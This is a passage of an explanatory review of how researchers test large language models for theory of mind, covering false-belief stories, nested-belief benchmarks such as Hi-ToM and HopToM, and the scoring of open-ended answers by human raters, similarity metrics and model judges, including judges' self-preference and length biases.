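# Theory of Mind in Large Language Models: What Open-Ended Questions Show

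## What theory of mind is and how language models are tested for it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions to other people and use them to explain or predict their behavior. For example, a person uses it when they see a colleague patting her pockets and conclude that she thinks she has lost her keys. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Researchers have recently looked for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of their tests consist of a short story about a few people and a question about what one of them thinks, wants or means.

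Theory of mind covers more than belief, though belief gets most of the attention. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) sorts the existing tests by a scheme that psychologists drew up from studies of children up to the age of five. Its seven categories are beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what someone can see or hear from where they are) and non-literal communication, which includes irony, white lies and tactless remarks. Children acquire these abilities at different ages. They begin to track what other people see and want before their first birthday, but they don't grasp that a person can believe something untrue until they are about four. Psychologists' best-known test of theory of mind checks whether a child understands this.

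### The Sally-Anne story and orders of belief

Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for the marble?

The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is, to check that the child followed the story. A child who answers "the box" to both questions has assumed that Sally knows what the child knows.

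The story depends on a character holding a belief that the reader knows is false. If Sally had stayed and watched, "the box" would be correct, and a child with no notion of Sally's mind could give that answer by reporting where the marble is. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) take two conditions for a valid test from the psychological literature: the mental state at issue must differ from the respondent's own, and no process simpler than theory of mind should be enough to produce the answer. Sally's false belief meets the first condition. It is much less clear that the story meets the second for a language model, which has probably been trained on many retellings and may not need theory of mind to complete it.

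The unexpected contents task is similar, but no object is moved. A bag holds popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and cannot see inside, reads the label. Sam should believe that the bag holds chocolate.

Psychologists classify such questions by order, the number of mental states nested inside one another. "Where will Sally look?" is first order. If Sally glances back through the window and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne does not notice her, then Sally knows the marble is in the box and Anne does not know that she knows. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is a second-order question, and its answer is the basket. A question about where the marble is has order zero. Hi-ToM, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models), includes questions from order zero to order four.

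Counting the "thinks" in a question can overstate how much reasoning it takes. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fourth-order question about where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move and saw each other watching, that one event settles the answer, which is wherever the cake went. The paper's alternative measure, effective order, is the number of separate events needed to settle Amy's belief, then Amy's belief about Ben's, and so on down the chain. Of the 120 fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, three have an effective order of four. In 85% of the 120, the right answer is the same as the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question.

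Other story tests require more than naming a place. In the hinting test, a character hints at what she wants, and the respondent works out what she hopes the other person will do. Faux pas stories contain a remark that unintentionally hurts or embarrasses someone, and the respondent has to spot it. In the strange stories, a character says something that is not literally true, as a lie, a joke, sarcasm or a double bluff, and the respondent explains why. In one strange story used by de Haan and colleagues, a boy is cleaning the kitchen cupboards when a packet of flour falls and bursts. His father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!"

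### Answer formats

Researchers can put the same story to a model in quite different ways, and the work left to the model changes with the format.

| Format | The Sally-Anne story in that format | What the respondent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Listed options | Where will Sally look: (a) the basket, (b) the box? | Tell the right answer from the wrong one |
| One word or short phrase | "Sally will look for her marble in the ..." | Produce the answer |
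| Free explanation | Why does Sally go to the basket? | Find the mental state that explains the act and put it into words |
| Free reply to a person | Sally writes: "Somebody has stolen my marble!" | Notice what Sally does not know, and write something that helps her |
| Action in an interaction | The respondent plays Anne and wins if Sally fails to find the marble | Predict where Sally will search and choose a move accordingly |

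Even a one-word answer can be open-ended, in the sense that the respondent supplies it rather than choosing from a list, and a computer can score it easily. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, had hundreds of thousands of responses to score. He avoided ordinary questions such as "What is in the bag?" because a model could answer "Popcorn", "The bag contains popcorn" or many other variants. Instead, he stopped the story mid-sentence so that the model's next word would show its prediction.

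Free explanations reveal more about a model's reasoning. De Haan and colleagues asked models why a character held a belief or made a remark, and gave full marks only when both the answer and the reasoning were right. Open-ended questions can also produce answers that nobody planned for. Two of the models considered whether the father in the flour story was being sarcastic, then decided that he had not yet seen the mess. That reading is probably wrong but not absurd, so a marker has to decide how much credit to give it.

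Games are the usual way to test whether models use theory of mind when they act. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee in a 150-round game. In each round, the employee either works or shirks while the employer, a program that adapts to the employee's play, either inspects or does not. The model has only two moves, so the game is less open-ended than an essay, but researchers don't have to ask it what the employer expects, because the model earns more if it works that out.

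### Why benchmarks list the options

Most large benchmarks nevertheless use multiple-choice questions. In *ToMBench*, a typical case, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain why. Psychologists' tests mostly use open-ended questions that experts score by hand, which works for a small study of children. For thousands of questions put to many models, it costs too much, and human markers disagree with one another. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote 2,860 new questions in Chinese and English, each with one correct option and wrong ones meant to look plausible, so that a computer could score them all exactly. The questions cover eight kinds of task, including false belief, hinting, strange stories and faux pas. The best model of the time, a version of GPT-4, averaged 75.3% across the tasks, compared with 85.4% for 20 graduate students.

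A multiple-choice score doesn't show whether a respondent could have thought of the answer without the options. In one ToMBench item, Mike wins a piano competition, his brother praises him, and Mike feels guilty. The question is why. One option is that his brother works all hours to pay for the lessons. Another is that the prize money will not buy a new piano, which a respondent can rule out because it would explain disappointment but hardly guilt. The story itself does not mention who pays for anything. Without the options, a respondent would have to think of a reason, and several would fit, which makes open answers to this question hard to mark. HopToM, a benchmark of nested beliefs by You and colleagues, leaves out options so that models cannot rely on them. Some shortcuts still work in this format. For example, a model that simply names an object's real location will be right whenever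 that is the answer.

Guessing also raises scores, and it raises them more when there are fewer options. Random guessing gets 50% with two options. Hi-ToM lists 15 for each question, according to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), so guessing there gets less than 7%. Chen and colleagues tried to control for lucky answers by passing a model on a story only if it got every question about that story right. Scores fell by at least 20 points for the models and 13.6 for the students, and the gap between the students and the best model grew from 10.1 points to 16.2. These changes are weaker evidence of guessing than they seem, because requiring several right answers lowers scores and can widen gaps anyway. If two respondents get 85% and 75% of single questions right, with their mistakes scattered at random, they will get three in a row right about 61% and 42%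 of the time, so the gap grows from 10 points to 19.

The largest omission may be that these tests don't measure whether a model notices unprompted that someone's belief matters. The question "Where does Sally think the marble is?" makes it clear that Sally's belief matters, but someone helping Sally find her marble has to notice this without being told. Chen and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing their work's limits, that being able to answer questions about mental states does not guarantee using that ability well with people. Researchers now call the two abilities explicit and applied theory of mind, or literal and functional. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that correctly predict a mental state in words do not always act in line with their prediction.

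The work-or-shirk game gives some idea of how much it helps to prompt a model to consider the other player. When the prompt contained only the rules and the record of past rounds, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash all earned significantly less than human players. Sohail and colleagues then had each model predict the employer's next move, and used that prediction to select the best reply. All three earned much more, and GPT-4.1 earned about as much as people did. But only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance, so the gains for DeepSeek and Gemini cannot have come from predicting the employer accurately.

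### The dispute of 2022 to 2024

The debate over whether language models have theory of mind began with a negative result. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, then one of the largest models, two sets of multiple-choice questions. On SocialIQa, which asks about motives and reactions in everyday situations and gives three options per question, GPT-3 got 55% right, more than 30 percentage points below people. On ToMi, a set of computer-generated variants of the Sally-Anne story with two options per question, it got 60% of the questions about characters' beliefs right, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. It got 90 to 100% of the factual questions right, so losing track of the objects could not alone explain its errors. Larger versions of GPT-3 did only slightly better than smaller ones, and Sap and colleagues doubted that increasing size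 alone would help.

Within months, Kosinski (2023) reported a positive result in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, the first version of his paper on sentence completions. He tested successive models on 40 false-belief stories. GPT-3 as released in 2020 solved about 40% of them, a version from January 2022 solved 70%, and GPT-3.5, from the end of that year, solved 90%. Kosinski suggested that the ability had arisen as a by-product of learning language from text full of people with differing beliefs.

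In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed a detail in each of Kosinski's stories. In one version, the bag of popcorn is transparent, so Sam can see what is in it. GPT-3.5 still completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", at a probability of 95%. It did the same when Sam could not read (98%), when a trusted friend had told her to ignore the label (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average, just as we wouldn't conclude that a machine has learned 99% of multiplication if it gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261.

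The probes were themselves sensitive to wording and spacing. With the transparent bag, a different prompt, "She loves eating", produced "popcorn" more often than "chocolate". Ullman had to correct an earlier draft in which a stray double space had reversed that result.

Kosinski replied that a few hand-picked failures don't establish a failure rate, and that a model that fails when the bag is transparent may lack the concept of transparency rather than the concept of belief. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) found some support for the second point in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They altered the transparent-container story piece by piece and concluded that models often failed to infer that a person who sees such a container recognises what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount in *Understanding Large Language Models* that stating such implications explicitly corrected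 many of the errors. This explanation does not cover the variation in which Sam wrote the label herself.

Kosinski also made the test harder by adding three near-copies of each false-belief story in which the character is not mistaken, plus reversed versions of all four. A model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to get credit for a task. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 20%, which supports Ullman's point, at least for that model. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved 75% of the tasks, about the same as six-year-olds.

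Current models pass the classic stories. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) investigates how they do it. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories with alterations like Ullman's, and models from 2025 got most of them right. The models failed two stories in which the object has moved but is in plain view when its owner returns. On one of them, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and gave the answer that fits the classic version.

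Researchers have since continued the dispute with harder questions and open-ended answers. HopToM consists mainly of 1,000 questions whose effective order equals their nominal order, set in stories with many more changes than Sally's. In tests by You and colleagues, four current models answered these questions in their own words, with no special prompting, and averaged 73.5% accuracy at first order and 20.0% at fourth. People also found the questions hard, answering a third correctly in a small trial in which they could not reread the story.

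## How free answers are scored

Kosinski could mark a sentence completion by checking a single word. An explanation of why someone acted can be worded in many ways, so scoring it means judging whether it has the same meaning as the right answer. Researchers calculate its similarity to a reference answer, ask another language model to judge it, or have people mark it against a rubric. All three methods require researchers to decide first what the right answer is, which can be the hardest part when the question is about other people's minds.

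### Human raters and Cohen's kappa

In *Automatic Scoring of an Open-Response Measure of Advanced Mind-Reading*, Wang, Dsouza and colleagues (2025) wrote a rubric, a guide to which answers earn credit, for a test based on true stories. They collected the stories from 17- and 18-year-olds, selected ten, and asked 1,733 people aged 13 to 30 to answer a question about each in their own words. The right answer was the storyteller's interpretation of what the people in the story were thinking.

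In one story, a girl who is sensitive to noise visits a Halloween attraction and feels self-conscious about having to keep her fingers in her ears. An actor playing a ferryman notices and brings her earplugs, staying in character throughout. Participants are asked why she appreciated that he stayed in character. The mark is for saying that he helped her without drawing attention to her needs. The rubric lists many acceptable versions, such as that he was discreet, made no fuss or didn't make her feel like a nuisance. "It didn't ruin the magic" gets no mark because it is incomplete, and "it kept it fun" gets none because it describes the situation but leaves out her point of view. On each of the ten questions, between 16% and 58% of participants got the mark.

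Two people can apply the same rubric differently, so researchers usually have them mark some of the same answers independently and measure how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading because raters would sometimes agree even if they marked at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each accept 60 of 100 answers. They both accept 52 and both reject 32, so their observed agreement is 0.84. If each had picked 60 answers at random, both would accept a given answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both would reject it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which makes chance agreement 0.52. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.67, which means the raters achieved two-thirds of the agreement possible beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives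 0.

The correction matters most when one label is much more common than the others. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) had three people label the beliefs of characters in short stories. All three agreed 94.6% of the time on whether a belief involved something unusual, such as deception or outdated information, but only 85.9% of the time on who in the story could know about it. Yet kappa, in a version for three raters, was lower for the first decision (0.63) than for the second (0.82). Hardly any of the beliefs involve anything unusual, so raters could agree nearly all the time by choosing "neutral" without reading the stories.

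Raters with a high kappa can still be wrong, since they may share a misreading. They can also change how they score after kappa is measured. Wang and colleagues trained four coders for at least 14 hours each, until their kappa with the lead coder was above 0.7. In later spot checks, two of the four had drifted away from the rubric on some questions. Marking took about 33 seconds an answer, or nearly 160 hours for the whole set.

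### Similarity to a reference answer

The easiest way to score a free answer is to compare its words with those of a reference answer. ROUGE-L, originally a metric for evaluating summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. In its simplest form, the score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in the two texts, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

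Suppose the question is where Sally thinks her marble is, and the reference answer is "Sally thinks the marble is still in the basket."

| Answer | Longest shared sequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Right: "She expects to find it in her basket, where she left it." | in … basket (2 words) | 2 × 2 / (12 + 9) = 0.19 |
| Wrong: "Sally thinks the marble is now in the box." | Sally thinks the marble is … in the (7 words) | 2 × 7 / (9 + 9) = 0.78 |

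The wrong answer scores four times as high as the right one. False-belief questions are especially prone to this scoring error because the right and wrong answers often differ by only a word or two.

BERTScore is meant to recognize paraphrases. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The metric matches every word in the answer with the most similar word in the reference, does the same in the other direction, and combines the two averages. "Expects" therefore gets some credit for resembling "thinks", but "box" also gets credit for resembling "basket", since both are containers. If the seven shared words in the wrong answer match perfectly, and "now" and "box" match "still" and "basket" at an invented but plausible 0.7, the wrong answer scores 0.93. The paraphrase could score higher than that only if nearly all of its 12 words had an almost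 perfect match, and "left" has no counterpart in the reference.

In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) applied both metrics to inferences about real conversations. The conversations were counseling sessions, emotional support chats and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For 300 extracts from the transcripts, nine people with master's degrees wrote down what one speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt and knew, and how far that speaker trusted the other. The researchers compared these inferences with those of 14 models, using both metrics and BLEU, which measures how many of an answer's short runs of words appear in the reference.

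All the scores were low and most were close together, with ROUGE-L ranging from 0.25 to 0.33 and BERTScore from 0.31 to 0.44. Kimi K2 and Mistral Nemo both scored 0.29 on ROUGE-L, and they scored 0.38 and 0.36 on BERTScore. But on multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of mental state, Kimi K2 was right 92 to 95% of the time, depending on the type of conversation, and Mistral Nemo 42 to 57%. Choosing an answer is a different task from writing one, but metrics that barely distinguish these two models probably measure wording more than understanding. Still, the metrics are quick and give the same result every time, and researchers have also used them on models' replies to Reddit users.

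### Model judges

A model judge can recognize that two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Its prompt normally contains the question, the answer to score, a reference answer or rubric, and scoring instructions. Researchers vary a good deal in what else they include in the prompt and in how much effort they put into checking the scores.

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the story, the question, the rubric and one participant's answer, and asked it to reply with a 1 or a 0. Its mark matched the human coders' mark for 89.4% of answers. After fine-tuning (further training) on answers that people had marked, it matched for 92.8%, with a kappa of 0.83. The original rubric, which people found hard to apply consistently, worked slightly better than GPT-4o's summary of it.

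Like raw agreement between people, these percentages overstate a grader's skill when most answers deserve the same mark. On the question that only 16% of participants got right, a grader that rejected every answer would be correct 84% of the time, and GPT-4o without fine-tuning was correct 87% of the time. Wang and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned model agreed with the lead coder more closely than the trained coders did in six of nine comparisons. However, all nine involved the two coders who had drifted from the rubric, on the questions where they had drifted, so the result is little evidence of how the model compares with a coder who is still following the rubric.

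Yadav and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Pro to compare the models' inferences with the human ones. Gemini received the conversation and both inferences, and gave up to three points each for making the same core claim about the speaker's mental state, tracing it to the same cause in the conversation, and being equally specific. Kimi K2 got 4.97 points out of 9 and Mistral Nemo 3.79, although ROUGE-L had scored them the same. The best model, Qwen 235B, averaged 1.82 for the core claim, where a 2 means that the two inferences agree in general direction but one is broader or narrower. Models did better on the cause and worse on specificity. They often picked out the same moment as people did but described it in more general terms. Yadav and colleagues did not check Gemini's scores against those of human markers, and they treat the scores as exploratory.

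*AffToM* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on videos, mostly short dramas and film clips, with questions about the characters' feelings. Most of the 1,922 questions are multiple-choice, but 100 are open-ended and involve three people. In one video, a man breaks up with his girlfriend because of a fortune-teller's prophecy. The model is asked what a woman in brown believes the man thinks his girlfriend feels and believes about his decision. GPT-5-mini gave each open-ended answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for the emotion and one for the rest of the content. It saw the question, the answer and a reference answer that people had checked against the video, but not the video itself. The researchers told it to ignore length, accept different wording, and not reward extra interpretations just because they seemed plausible.

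The last instruction keeps a model from scoring well by saying that the girlfriend could be hurt, angry or relieved and getting credit for whichever is right. Under these rules GPT-5.5 averaged 3.03 and Qwen3.5-27B came second with 2.34, while most models averaged below 2. To check the judge, one person marked 100 answers from each of two models. The rank correlation between the person's scores and the judge's was between 0.73 and 0.79, so the two put the answers in roughly the same order. The correlation would be just as high if every one of the judge's scores were a point too high.

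In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh and colleagues gave models 895 stories from ToMBench and asked them to list the facts of each story and every character's beliefs, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. GPT-5 matched each list against a reference list. The F1 score combines the share of the model's items that match the reference with the share of the reference items that the model found. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 61.6 out of 100. It scored 78 on plain facts but only 53 on what characters believe about the world.

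These lists reveal mistakes that an ordinary question would miss. Bawatneh and colleagues found cases in which a model answered every multiple-choice question about a story correctly but wrote in its list that an absent character knew what had happened. Gemma 3 27B came second of nine models at writing out beliefs and last on the multiple-choice questions about the same stories.

Bawatneh and colleagues also checked their judge more thoroughly than the other two benchmarks did. On 126 lists, GPT-5 agreed with people on 87.8% of the matches, with a kappa of 0.76. It was somewhat generous, giving an average F1 of 64.5 where human markers gave 58.2. Another candidate, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed with people 75.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.44. When they used it in place of GPT-5, the scores of all five models they compared rose by 14 to 19 points, but only two neighboring models traded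 places in the ranking. An F1 from a model judge is therefore more useful for ranking models than for measuring how well any of them understands a story.

### Biases of model judges

Rankings are reliable only if the judge treats all models alike. Many judges prefer longer answers. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of models that judge responses about images, judges tended to favor a wordier version of a response over an original with the same meaning. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. According to a catalog of biases in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased* (2026), judges can also react to the emotional tone of a response, which is a particular worry when the questions are about feelings.

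Judges also tend to favor their own answers and those of related models. This bias is hard to measure because a judge's own text may actually be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) avoided this problem by using tasks in which a program can check whether a response meets each requirement. Even with a rubric this precise, judges could be over 50% more likely to wrongly mark a failed requirement as met when they had written the response themselves.

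Hiding the names of the models doesn't help much either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges ranked their own answers to medical questions higher than the other judges did, and revealing which model wrote each answer changed the effect by only about 8%. Judges may be responding to familiar style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of a response and the data used in the later stages of a judge's training both affect how strongly the judge prefers its own work. Pombal and colleagues found that combining several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

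As a precaution, Bawatneh and colleagues left GPT-5 out of the comparison it judged. In *AffToM*, the judge was GPT-5-mini, and it gave the highest scores to GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model. The human check covered only answers from two Qwen models, so it cannot show whether the judge scored GPT-5.5 too high. GPT-5.5 also came first on the multiple-choice questions, which needed no judge. It probably gave the best open-ended answers too, though the judge may have inflated its lead.

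### When several readings are reasonable

Even a perfectly consistent marker would need to know which answer is right. The test by Wang and colleagues has an advantage over invented stories here, because the earplugs story has a real person to ask. But people can have several reasons for being pleased, and the girl may well have enjoyed the actor's performance too. Under the rubric, her relief at not being singled out is the key reason and the performance is an extra, so a reader who mentions only the performance gets no credit for an answer that may be true. The storyteller also has less authority on questions about someone else in the story, because they had to infer that person's thoughts.

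Most references come from outsiders, who can disagree with one another. In the reference for the breakup video, the girlfriend believes the man is serious about leaving and feels hurt and confused. Qwen3.5-27B wrote that she feels betrayed and thinks his decision rests on a false prophecy. Someone watching the video might well accept both. The judge could not check the video for evidence, so it could only compare the answer with the reference. The rule against extra interpretations stops models from hedging, but they also lose marks for a good interpretation that the people who prepared the reference did not think of.

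Yadav and colleagues had a similar difficulty with real conversations. In one multiple-choice task, they gave models a list of a speaker's mental states, without the conversation, and asked which of four continuations fitted. The right option was what the two people had said next, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. Almost half of the questions failed review because a conversation can reasonably go in more than one direction, and the human reviewers could not settle on a single right answer. On 20 of the questions that passed, a professional counselor got every answer right and a second expert got 16.

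Gemini 3 Pro scored 80 to 87% on the surviving questions, but nine of the 14 models scored below 25%, the rate expected from guessing, in every type of conversation. Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models cannot use mental states to predict what people will say. Scores so far below chance, as low as 6% for GPT-4.1, suggest that something also drew the models towards the wrong options. They may have preferred GPT-4o's tidy dialogue to a transcript of real speech, much as judges prefer a familiar style.

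On the same benchmark, untrained human participants who were given the conversation and four possible mental states chose the official answer only 24 to 32% of the time. When several of them got a question wrong, they nearly always chose the same wrong option. Yadav and colleagues take this as a sign that the wrong options were convincing. The same pattern would also appear if ordinary readers shared an interpretation that the answer key excludes. Neither explanation fits the easier questions very well. For example, the official answer to one question is that a person who has just agreed to give a dollar to charity intends to give a dollar.

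Using several reference answers would allow for more than one good reading if an answer had to match only one of them. Yadav and colleagues instead averaged the similarity scores over all the available references, so an answer that matches one person's reading exactly loses marks for differing from another's.

The choice of reference list can change which model ranks first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists for *OmniToM* after its lists came closest to those of human experts in a trial on 21 stories, with an F1 of 72.9. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced them with lists by Mistral Large, the runner-up in that trial, scores rose by 1.6 to 7.1 points and Gemma 3 27B overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro for first place.

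*DialToM* gives no score for one person's written inference against another's, and *AffToM* gives none for people's answers to its open-ended questions. Without a human score under the same marking, it is hard to say whether GPT-5.5's 3.03 out of 5 is poor or close to what a careful viewer would get. People chose the right answer 84.6% of the time on the multiple-choice questions about several people's feelings, but there they could recognize the answer instead of having to write it. For *OmniToM*, two experts separately listed the beliefs in the 21 trial stories, then compared their lists. They had to add, delete or reword 70 of the 430 beliefs before they agreed.

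## The same questions with and without answer options

Open-ended answers are easy to mark when the right answer is the name of a place. Researchers can then ask a model the same question with and without a list of options and see what difference the options make.

### FANToM's six questions about one belief

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of the same questions with and without answer options in *FANToM*. They generated 256 conversations in which someone misses part of the discussion. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away the others discuss Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. The model is then asked what breed Kailey thinks the dog is. Kailey doesn't know, so a model that answers "a golden retriever" has wrongly treated information from the conversation as something she knows.

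Kim and colleagues asked about each missed fact in six ways. The model answered the belief question once in its own words and once by choosing between two options. It also listed who knew the fact and who could answer a question about it, then answered yes or no on both points for each person. The best version of GPT-4 chose the right belief 73.3% of the time and gave it in its own words 65.3% of the time. It listed exactly the people who could answer the question 37.8% of the time, and it got all six formats right for 8.2% of the facts. Students who answered the two-option question and made the two lists got all three right 87.5% of the time.

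The eight-point gap between choosing and writing an answer is hard to interpret. Guessing between two options gets 50%, and the marking of free answers was also close to a two-way choice, because a program checked whether the model's answer was nearer in meaning to the right option or the wrong one. Falcon 40B, a much weaker model, beat GPT-4 on free answers, scoring 72.1% with a prompt to reason step by step, but scored only 51.7% with the two options. Kim and colleagues warn that a nonsensical answer can be nearer to the right option by chance. Questions about where an object is allow a cleaner comparison, because they have one short answer that a marker can check exactly.

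### How many events a nested belief depends on

HopToM consists of such questions. You and colleagues designed it around effective order, the number of separate events needed to settle a nested belief. In their cake story, one event was enough, because all four people saw the last move together. The same question, where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is, has an effective order of four if they leave one at a time:

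| What happens | Who sees it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| The cake is on the table | Amy, Ben, Carol, Dan | Where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is |
| Dan leaves, and Carol moves the cake to the shelf | Amy, Ben, Carol | Where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks it is |
| Carol leaves, and Ben moves it to the fridge | Amy, Ben | Where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is |
| Ben leaves, and Amy moves it to the oven | Amy | Where Amy thinks it is |

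The correct answer is now "the table". A respondent who forgets about Dan will say "the shelf", and one who forgets about Carol too will say "the fridge". Both would have been right in the first version of the story.

A question that names *k* people has *k* layers, like the four in the last column of the table. For each layer *j*, let *s*<sub>j</sub> be the latest event that settles it. The effective order is the number of different events among *s*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *s*<sub>k</sub>, so it ranges from one to *k*.

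Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions rarely require four layers of reasoning about belief because of how the stories work. In the stories in *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023), five people enter a room, and each in turn may move an object before leaving. Some stories repeat this for two or three rounds, and half of them add claims, often false, that people make afterwards. In a single round without claims, the answer to a nested question of any depth is where the object was when the first of the people named in it left. The four layers depend on four different events only if people left in the reverse of the order in which the question names them, as in the table above, and the object moved between each departure and the next. When a program picks the names at random, they fall in that order one time in 24.

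You and colleagues calculated effective order for three existing benchmarks using the logs of the programs that generated their stories. ToMi is the set of Sally-Anne variants on which GPT-3 did badly in 2022, and ExploreToM is a newer set that a program builds to be hard for models.

| Benchmark | Highest order | Questions at that order | Average effective order | Share at full effective order |
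|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |
| HopToM | 5 | 200 | 5.00 | 100% |

In Hi-ToM, 89 of the 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of one or two. Of the lost layers, 54% are lost because an extra person in the question shared the event that had already settled an outer layer. Another third are lost because people saw different parts of the story but the object did not move in between. In the rest, a single statement reveals several layers at once. A high score on Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can keep four people's views apart.

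The audit also found inconsistencies in Hi-ToM's official answers. Each question appears twice, in two versions of the prompt, and the official answers to the two copies differ for 138 of the 600 questions, including 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions.

### HopToM's results without options

You et al. planned who would see, hear or misunderstand what before writing any of HopToM's stories. They made ten plots with ten variants each, and wrote every variant as both a narrative and a dialogue. The plots involve secret observers, lies, honest mistakes and news that arrives late. Each of the 200 texts has five full-order questions, whose effective order equals the number of people named, and four control questions that allow a shortcut.

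They tested four recent models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They did not request thinking in the main runs. The table gives the percentage of full-order questions that each model answered correctly in its own words.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
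| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average of the four | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Average, prompted to reason step by step (narratives only) | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Average, thinking on | – | – | – | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| People (three stories) | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

Models scored low on fourth-order questions largely because they answered without reasoning first. Prompting them to reason step by step roughly doubled their scores, and turning on thinking tripled them. Models with thinking on still got about four in ten wrong.

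For some models, fifth-order questions are no harder than fourth-order ones. In HopToM, as in the cake table, the deeper layers depend on earlier events, so the answer to a fifth-order question tends to be one of the first places in the story. You and colleagues suggest that a model can sometimes answer correctly just by naming an early location.

The human figures come from a pilot with 20 people from an online survey panel in China, each of whom answered 27 questions about three stories. They could not reread a story while answering, whereas the models had the full text, so the pilot is partly a memory test and does not show how well a careful reader would do. Each figure in the table is also based on only 60 answers to three questions. People did as well at third order as at first, which suggests that the particular questions mattered a lot. The most useful comparison is within the pilot.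 At fourth order, participants got 41.7% of the control questions right and 6.7% of the full-order ones, so people seem to benefit from the shortcuts too.

You and colleagues also built HopTrace, a method that combines a model with an ordinary program. The model reads the story once and lists the events, noting who saw each one and who knew that those people had seen it. The program searches the whole list separately for each layer of the question and returns the answer from the last layer. On the narratives, HopTrace answered 76.6% of full-order questions correctly, compared with 55.2% for step-by-step prompting. At fourth order with thinking on, it raised the average from 60.5% to 83.2%.

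Accuracy fell by 39.9 points when the program worked backwards from one person's belief to the next instead of running separate searches. When You and colleagues gave the program correct lists of events for 90 questions, it answered all of them correctly, compared with 73.1% when models wrote the lists. They conclude that the remaining errors on these questions come from turning the story into a list. That conclusion is reasonable, but the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the program applies the same rules that define the right answers.

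### Adding seven options to HopToM

To test the effect of format, You and colleagues gave the same four models the 900 questions about the narratives, including the controls, as multiple-choice questions with seven options. One option is correct, and five are other possibilities mentioned in the story, which can include the true state of affairs and the answer to a shorter version of the question. The seventh is "I don't know", which is never correct.

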